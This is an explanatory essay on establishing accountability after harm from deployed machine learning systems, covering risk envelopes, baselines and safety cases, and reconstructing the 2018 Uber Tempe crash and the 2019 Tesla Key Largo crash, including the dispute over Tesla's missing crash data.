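# Accountability after harm: establishing whether a deployed machine learning system departed from expected behaviour

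## What has to be established after a system causes harm

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Carmakers use them to steer vehicles, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, and software companies to build chatbots and agents. Even when these systems work as designed, they sometimes make mistakes, and some of those mistakes hurt people. An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of such a system leads to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have led to harm but did not. After an incident, somebody has to work out what the system did, whether people had judged that behaviour acceptable before releasing the system, why it happened, and who is accountable.

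Several parties may have to answer for the harm. The *developer* builds the system, the *deployer* puts it to use, and the *operator* supervises it at the time. A company testing its own driverless car is both developer and deployer, and the employee in the driver's seat is the operator. When a hospital buys a prediction model from a software vendor, the vendor is the developer and the hospital is the deployer, and each may know only part of what happened.

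### Control before the event and after it

Regulators can control a risky product *ex ante*, before the event, or *ex post*, after it. Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2021), in *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, illustrate the difference with two American agencies. The Food and Drug Administration typically requires several phases of clinical trials before a company can sell a new drug. The company must produce the data, and the process is deliberately slow. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees cars, works mostly *ex post*. It sets safety standards, but manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency's strongest power is to recall faulty cars already on the road.

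Slow approval can keep a useful drug from people who need it. Quick release moves the search for faults to the period after sale and, as Cooper and colleagues point out, tends to move the work of gathering evidence from the company to the agency. An accident investigator can see from a drug's approval file which risks the agency knew about and accepted. A self-certified car may have no comparable public document, in which case the investigator first has to find out what anyone expected of the car.

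Cooper and colleagues' proposal concerns distributed systems, in which many computers or sensors share the work of reaching a decision. Such systems trade accuracy against speed. A car that takes an extra half-second to confirm that a pedestrian is directly ahead may hit the pedestrian, while a car approaching a deep pothole can slow down and look longer. Engineers set this balance, and outsiders rarely see the setting. Cooper and colleagues want computer scientists to build tools that expose it, so that officials can tell after an accident whether a system "deviated further than expected" from what the earlier risk assessment had accepted. Such tools are needed when the margin is a few tenths of a second, because a bug and a deliberate engineering choice can then look the same from outside. Some failures are obvious without them. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian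 in 2018 went more than six seconds without reaching a decision, which was clearly too long to be a deliberate trade-off.

The paper is a call for research and does not present a tool or draft a rule. The comparison it proposes can be applied to other kinds of system, but it works only if someone specified the expected behaviour beforehand.

### What an investigator can find

The *risk envelope* of a system is the range of behaviour, conditions of use and rates of harm that people judged acceptable before deployment. A *baseline* is a written or measured statement of that envelope, which an investigator can compare with what the system did. *Deviation* is behaviour outside the envelope. A system can injure someone without deviating, and it can also deviate for months before anyone is hurt, if anyone ever is. An injury alone therefore establishes little about whether the system deviated, and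 the inquiry can end in any of three findings.

If the system departed from its expected behaviour, investigators next look for the cause, which determines who has to explain the departure. If a software update introduced a fault, the developer has to explain it. If a hospital ran a model on patients unlike any in the developer's tests, the hospital has to explain that decision, and perhaps so does the vendor who sold the model for that use. An operator should answer for missing an error only if a person in that position could realistically have caught it.

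A system may also cause harm while staying within its expected limits, when a risk that people knowingly accepted comes true. Nothing has malfunctioned, so there is little point in asking the engineers to find a bug. The people to question are those who accepted the risk, either the agency that approved the product or the manufacturer, if it certified itself. They have to justify their judgement that this harm was worth accepting at this rate, including to the person harmed, who may still have a good claim to compensation.

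An investigation may also find that nobody had assessed the risk at all. The baseline then has no entry to compare with what happened, and the envelope itself was deficient. Whoever drew up the envelope is accountable for that, and how much blame they deserve depends on whether a competent assessment would have found the hazard. Safety engineers have long-standing methods for finding hazards, such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists everything a system has to do and every way each function can go wrong. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and chance of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. A hazard missing from the list gets no score and no safeguard. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies and reports that the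 industry's handling of social and ethical risks was disjointed and inconsistent, so unlisted hazards were probably common.

A company under investigation would prefer a finding that it openly accepted the risk, or that nobody could have known about it, to a finding that its system broke its own limits. This is a good reason to consult what people wrote before the event, when they had less at stake in the wording.

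### The forms a baseline takes

The simplest baseline is a list of permitted operating conditions. For a driverless car, engineers call this list the operational design domain. It covers the types of road, places, speeds, light and weather permitted for self-driving. An investigator can often use a map and a weather record to check whether the car was operating within these conditions, but the list gives no measure of how well the car should drive when they are met.

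A validated error rate does give such a measure. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum (2022) imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers have tested and found 94 per cent accurate. It should make about 60 mistakes in a thousand cases, so one missed tumour does not prove that the detector departed from expected behaviour. The investigator needs outcomes for many patients. Accuracy can also fall with no change to the model, through *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data on which its developers built or tested it. Cooper and her colleagues worry more about the case where accuracy stays at 94 per cent. Developers can then treat the six mistakes in a hundred as a fixed property of the machine, and nobody may ask who decided that 94 per cent was good enough for release.

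A *safety case* is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, is based on safety cases. It was first published in 2020, and developers may show conformance through both self-assessment and independent assessment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard requires them to attach safety performance indicators to the argument. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, if a camera misses 1 per cent of objects, that figure becomes an indicator only once the developer has stated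 what miss rate the car can tolerate, given its other sensors, and which safety claim fails above that rate.

Koopman and Kane also explain why a single crash may not invalidate the safety case. Suppose the developer has budgeted for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. An incident might be the budgeted one or part of a trend, and only the history of the whole fleet can show which. If a fleet has driven 50 million kilometres and incidents occur independently at exactly the budgeted rate, the expected number is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. One incident is therefore weak evidence of deviation from the budgeted rate. The chance of three or more is about 1.4 per cent, so three incidents would be hard to attribute to chance.

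*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that although a breached threshold shows that a safety claim is false, the claim can also be false when no threshold is breached. The paper suggests watching for losses that occur with no lower-level indicator in breach, since these reveal that the chosen indicators were insufficient. After a crash, that pattern would point an investigator towards a risk that the developer never measured. A more basic difficulty is that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of remaining risk *as the safety case defines it*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that whoever writes the safety case therefore has to decide what "safe" means. The writer is often the company whose conduct is later in question.

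General-purpose language models have no fixed task on which to measure an error rate, so the nearest thing to a baseline is often a published specification of behaviour. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) calls a "public description of how we want our models to behave". The October 2026 revision arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to what people intend (which OpenAI treats as the foundation), minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. A plain breach of a firm boundary would be easy to recognise, but people can disagree about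 whether a model gave enough weight to a foreseeable consequence. The worked examples may not help much with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give no guidance in difficult cases. Since OpenAI revises the text, an investigator also has to establish which version was in force on the day of the incident.

Older industries state their limits as rates of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability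 thresholds instead, which call for extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, so an investigator has no accepted rate of harm to compare with. Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a reference point, such as human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the reference point keeps moving, total risk can rise while each comparison looks acceptable.

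### Who answers, and to whom

*Accountability* is the duty of a person or organisation to explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an oversight committee. Under this definition, a company that publishes its own account of a crash has not yet been accountable to anyone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* breaks the idea into who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, argues that nobody should trust a company's allocation of blame without transparent, qualified and independent review, and that no system routinely provides such review.

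*Liability*, a legal duty to compensate or be punished, is only one possible consequence. Under strict liability, the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it whether or not anyone proves that it did something wrong. The 2022 paper favours this for harms with many contributors, because otherwise the victims bear the cost of "bad luck". That seems right for compensation, but a company can pay without explaining what happened, so strict liability may leave the factual questions open.

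Finding someone to answer for harm caused by a computer system was already difficult before machine learning. Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems in 1996 and re-examined them with three co-authors in 2022. She called the best known barrier *many hands*. In machine learning, one team frames the task and gathers the data, another picks a type of model, others train it and choose among the results, and someone else monitors it in use. Many teams start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. A harmful error could come from any of these stages or from several together. Even so, Nissenbaum and her co-authors regard tracing the error as a solvable technical problem, not a limit on what anyone can know.

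Programmers have always been able to present "*bugs*" as a natural hazard of software, and machine learning strengthens this excuse because some statistical error is unavoidable. A similar excuse is *the computer as scapegoat*, in which people talk as if the system itself were to blame. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a causal part but had no intentions. If a victim rejects the reply that the model was performing within its stated error rate, the developer can call the mistake a bug, and if the victim rejects that, the developer can go back to the error rate. An investigator can prevent this switching by insisting on one of the three findings and asking for the evidence behind it.

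The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which companies claim strong property rights over their systems while disclaiming responsibility for them. Terms of service exclude liability, and vendors cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles and robots have also blamed users, sometimes for misusing a system whose proper use the manufacturers had described badly. This may be the biggest practical obstacle of the four to an inquiry after harm, because the party with the most to lose often owns the evidence.

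*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, points out that safety regimes rest on the assumption that somebody can reconstruct an incident afterwards. Reconstruction depends on *logs*, the records a system makes automatically as it runs, which the law requires only in some cases. Someone also has to notice the incident. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The true share detected internally is likely higher than 5 per cent, because the database probably misses many problems that companies caught and fixed quietly. For 77 per cent of the incidents, the researchers found no sign of the monitoring after release that European law requires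 for high-risk systems. They searched incident reports for keywords, so this figure reflects only what outsiders can see, and some of the missing records may exist inside the companies.

An inquiry into any incident, whether the system drives a car or answers questions, therefore has to settle four things:

1. What was the expected behaviour, and where had anyone written it down?
2. How did investigators show a departure from it, or how could they have?
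3. What evidence did that take, and who held it?
4. Who had to answer for the harm, and to whom?

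## The 2018 Uber crash: a full public reconstruction

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software, so Uber was both developer and deployer of the system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat as the operator.

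The four questions can be answered unusually fully in this case because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings. Its final report was *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software. The agency looks for causes so it can recommend changes, and it does not assign fault or liability. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accident.

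Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the investigation as parties. An NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo made up the group that examined the software. This gave the NTSB access to people who understood the system, but the company under investigation also helped to establish the facts.

### What Uber had written down

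Uber had a list of permitted operating conditions. The software would engage only on routes that Uber had already mapped. In Tempe, the company limited testing to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. The car met these conditions on the evening of the crash. It was travelling just under 45 mph on a dry, lit road, along a mapped route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

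Rules also required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel.

Uber had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. No regulator held an approved statement of the risks either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Uber published its first one in November 2018, eight months after Herzberg's death. Arizona did not require an application from a company that kept a person in the car.

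### The last ten seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, which was the positions where the sensors had already found it, and from a goal associated with its classification. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

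The NTSB built this timeline from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | None | Car speeds up for a higher speed limit |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | No history; stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | History lost; stationary |
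| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | History lost at each switch; stationary or moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | History lost; stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | History lost; stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round to the right |
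| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel, which switches the software off |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | Vasquez brakes |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. The software could have detected this from a few successive positions, but it kept discarding them. It could in principle have predicted that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from measured movement and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did at any point. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

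The car slowed by about 1 mph between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, and not in response to the pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds, the software followed Uber's rule for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits when the delay ended, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise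 it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Removing the delay, which has attracted much of the attention, would not by itself have prevented the collision. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Earlier braking would have reduced the impact speed, but to avoid the collision within those limits, the software had to predict Herzberg's path sooner.

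### Where the evidence came from

| Evidence | What it helped to establish | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving-system logs and a playback of sensor data | Detections, classifications, predicted paths, speeds | Uber |
| Video from inside and outside the car | Where Vasquez was looking; the moments before impact | Uber |
| Log of the tablet on the dashboard | When Vasquez last used it | Uber |
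| Descriptions of the design | Rules for tracking and braking; why the factory braking was off | Uber and Volvo |
| Policies, training and disciplinary records, earlier crashes | What Uber expected of operators and already knew | Uber |
| Data from Volvo's built-in modules | A check on the car's recorded motion | The car itself, examined by the NTSB |
| Video-streaming records | A television show streaming from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. | Streaming companies, through Tempe police |
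| Interviews | Working practice and Vasquez's account | Vasquez, other operators, her supervisor |
| Visibility and braking tests at the site | What a driver could have seen, and how fast the car could stop | Tempe police; NTSB staff also studied visibility |
| Simulation of the factory braking | Whether it would have prevented the crash | Volvo |
| Track test of the factory braking | The same question, with a dummy pushing a bicycle | Thatcham Research, a British organisation |
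| Simulation with later software | Whether Uber's changes would have prevented the crash | Uber |

Having several kinds of evidence mattered because some of it was misleading. The dashboard video, in which Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, understated how far ahead a driver could see. Four nights after the crash, at the same hour, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The inside camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

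The evidence of how Uber's software had classified Herzberg was the most important and the hardest to check. Volvo's modules held nothing on it, so the investigators depended on data and a playback that Uber provided. The modules had recorded much of the same information about speed and motion as Uber's system, and the NTSB confirmed that the two sets agreed.

Volvo and Uber each supplied a *counterfactual replay*, a rerun of the events with one thing changed. The XC90 came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its automatic braking left on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other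 three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which the feature was supposed to work for pedestrians. Thatcham's test of a real car at the correct speed is therefore valuable support, because the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence about any single cause, because Uber had changed many things at once and was testing its own fixes.

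### Whether the system deviated

Cooper and colleagues interpret this crash as a case of indecision that lasted more than six seconds, which they consider too long to be a deliberate trade-off between accuracy and speed. They add that the car's sensors did not all indicate a pedestrian until after the car had hit her.

The NTSB's timeline shows that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and never identified her as a pedestrian. The software still made a definite prediction of her path at each step. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction put her outside the car's path, so the car kept going. These predictions were wrong largely because engineers had chosen to discard an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Engineers had also deliberately delayed emergency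 braking and ruled out braking that would only soften an impact. The car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed all four rules.

Cooper and colleagues' idea fits the one-second delay better than the seconds before it. Uber gave up a second of braking to be more certain that the hazard was real, and someone had chosen the length of that delay. They are also right that slowing down while the classification kept changing would probably have been safe, because, as they note, no other cars were on the road, but the software had no rule for slowing down in that situation.

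The wrong classifications are harder to judge. Uber did not intend the software to mistake a woman with a bicycle for a car, but engineers expect a system under development to make some errors of this kind. An investigator would need Uber's stated error rate for pedestrians at night to tell whether these errors were outside the expected range, and the NTSB cites no such figure. The most defensible conclusion is that the software ran largely as built, and that nobody had properly assessed the risk of running it on that road.

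Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Its operator training included motorised dummies that simulated them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. Uber had in effect left the hazard to the operator, and it then made her job harder. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. After installing the tablet, Uber gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those cases were a warning that operators, its main safeguard, were unreliable.

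Uber could give a reason for each of these decisions, including the one to switch off Volvo's braking. A competent risk assessment would have considered the decisions together. Uber also later solved the technical problem with leaving Volvo's braking on. By December 2018 it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

### Who answered for the death

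The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB addressed recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal highway safety agency and an association of state vehicle administrators, but had no power to punish any of them.

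Prosecutors reached their decision about Uber eight months before the NTSB's final report. The county attorney for Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a conflict of interest. According to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*, the Maricopa office had previously partnered with Uber. In a one-page letter in March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell how she weighed Uber's safety practices. She added that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

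Uber also settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The settlement may have compensated them, but it did not require Uber to defend its decisions in a civil trial.

The case against Vasquez took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, and she pleaded guilty on 28 July 2023, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The plea was to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the hearing Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had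 put her in the car without a second employee.

The defence also disputed what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said that the television show was playing on her personal phone, which lay on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The streaming records establish only that the show was playing, so they cannot settle whether she was watching it. The inside camera did not capture the bottom of the console, where the NTSB believed her phone was. She was not watching the road on either account, but if the defence was right, her employer's messages contributed to her distraction.

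### The operator as a moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology and its reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, applied the idea to the safety driver in the Uber car, as well as to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane.

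The outcome in Tempe looks like what Elish describes. The only person convicted was the operator, who had designed none of the software and had not chosen to work alone. When she was charged, Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported safety advocates' fear that prosecutors were holding her accountable but not her employer or the company that designed the vehicle.

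A serious reply is that Vasquez did have control and failed to use it. She could override the software at any time by steering or braking. The NTSB calculated that the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead and within a normal driver's field of view. Full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. The agency put the time available to an attentive operator at two to four seconds. Cooper and colleagues doubt that an attentive operator could have responded in time, citing an average of 17 seconds for a person to take over from an automated car. That average seems a poor guide to how quickly someone would react if they were already watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber's rules required.

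People may not be able to keep watching like that for hours. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. It called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the NTSB's conclusion about Vasquez contradicts its own analysis. "Contradicts" is too strong, since a predictable lapse can still cause a crash. The criticism is stronger when applied to the NTSB's ranking of causes. If a company relies on a safeguard that research and its own disciplinary records show to be weak, that decision is as plausible a main cause as the lapse that followed.

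Elish's argument therefore applies only in part. Vasquez bore some responsibility because she broke a rule that existed to prevent this kind of death, and she could have prevented this one by putting her phone away. But a fair division of responsibility would also have included Uber, since only Uber could change how its cars were staffed and monitored. When it resumed testing, it put two employees in each car again and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

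## Tesla and Cruise: when the company holds the crash data

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber gave investigators its logs and explained them. The people who looked into two later crashes had more trouble. In Florida, Tesla told the family of a woman killed in the crash that it did not have the most important data, although the data was on its servers. In San Francisco, Cruise had video of its driverless car dragging a pedestrian, but its staff did not mention the dragging when they met regulators.

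### The Key Largo crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane road with almost no lighting. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

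McGee was using Autopilot. Its cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system on the industry's automation scale, so the driver has to supervise it at all times. Tesla was the developer and McGee was the operator.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes.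 Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert but no recorded reason. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

Tesla warned in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". But its software let drivers turn Autopilot on almost anywhere, including Card Sound Road, whereas Uber's would not engage away from its mapped routes. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer.

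### The missing snapshot

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash. It does not save what the cameras detected or what the driving software planned to do. Teslas also make a much fuller record, which the company calls a snapshot. After a crash, the Autopilot computer compresses its data into one file and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network. Tesla's servers unpack the file, and engineers can use it to make an "augmented video" that labels the objects the car detected and shows its planned path.

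McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed they had received it, and the car then marked its copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. From then on, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open without forensic work.

The police asked for the data a month later. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and then told him what to write in his request. Tesla sent him call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 he took the car's two computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some files and told him they were corrupted. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, and that Tesla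 withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on was risky because it can then start updating its software and overwrite a file marked for deletion.

Benavides's sister, acting for the estate, sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Their lawyers began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's account of its search. Staff searched an index for the Autopilot computer's ID number and the trip number. They found front-camera video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had already produced all the log data it had.

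The plaintiffs recovered the data because the Highway Patrol still had the computers five years after the crash. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this was how he would destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy of the chip. In October 2024 he found the deleted file within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the snapshot from the beginning.

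Tesla has always said this was a mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden data that helped its case. The plaintiffs alleged a deliberate cover-up. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data were never deleted or corrupted.

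Judge Bloom had ruled on this in April 2025, three months before the trial. She found Tesla negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs had asked her to decide the whole case in their favour, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused, partly because they now had the data and enough time to use it, and ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and analysing it. Electrek's timeline is useful for the order of events, but its accusation of deliberate deception goes further than her finding.

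If the police had thrown the computers away, a negligent search would have done as much damage as a dishonest one. Insurers often sell wrecked cars for parts. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson recalls cases where those parts ended up all over North America, and he advises owners to ask their insurer to hold the car. Philip Koopman, who writes on safety cases, adds that nobody should touch the computer and that someone should document who has handled the memory card inside it. This advice helps owners, but Benavides's family did not own the car and had no control over the wreck. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

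Keeping a second copy outside the company would be a better safeguard. The car already sends its snapshot automatically, so it could send another to a regulator or a sealed archive at the same time. Some owners would object to the government storing records of their journeys, but the archive could be limited to serious crashes. In this case, an airbag deploying triggered the upload.

### What the data showed

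Both sides used the recovered data at trial. The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through the Tahoe. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, which left roughly 1.9 seconds after the first detection and 1.3 seconds after the second. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 0.8 g, takes around 160 feet from that speed, so the car might just have stopped in time if it had braked fully as soon as it detected the vehicle. An alarm at 170 feet would have come too late for McGee to avoid the crash, though he might have slowed the car a little.

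The plaintiffs also argued that the log data would show the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. If so, a prompt alarm could have given a driver just enough time to react and stop. Establishing when the car could have detected the Tahoe therefore depended on the kind of data that had gone missing.

Tesla interpreted the same video differently. McGee accepted that, if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away. The jury could find from the data both that he had plenty of time and that the car gave him no help.

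### A defect without a malfunction

Under Florida law, one kind of product defect is a manufacturing defect, which means that a particular car differed from its maker's design. This is close to the idea of deviation. Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before the trial (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The jury heard claims that the design itself was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings.

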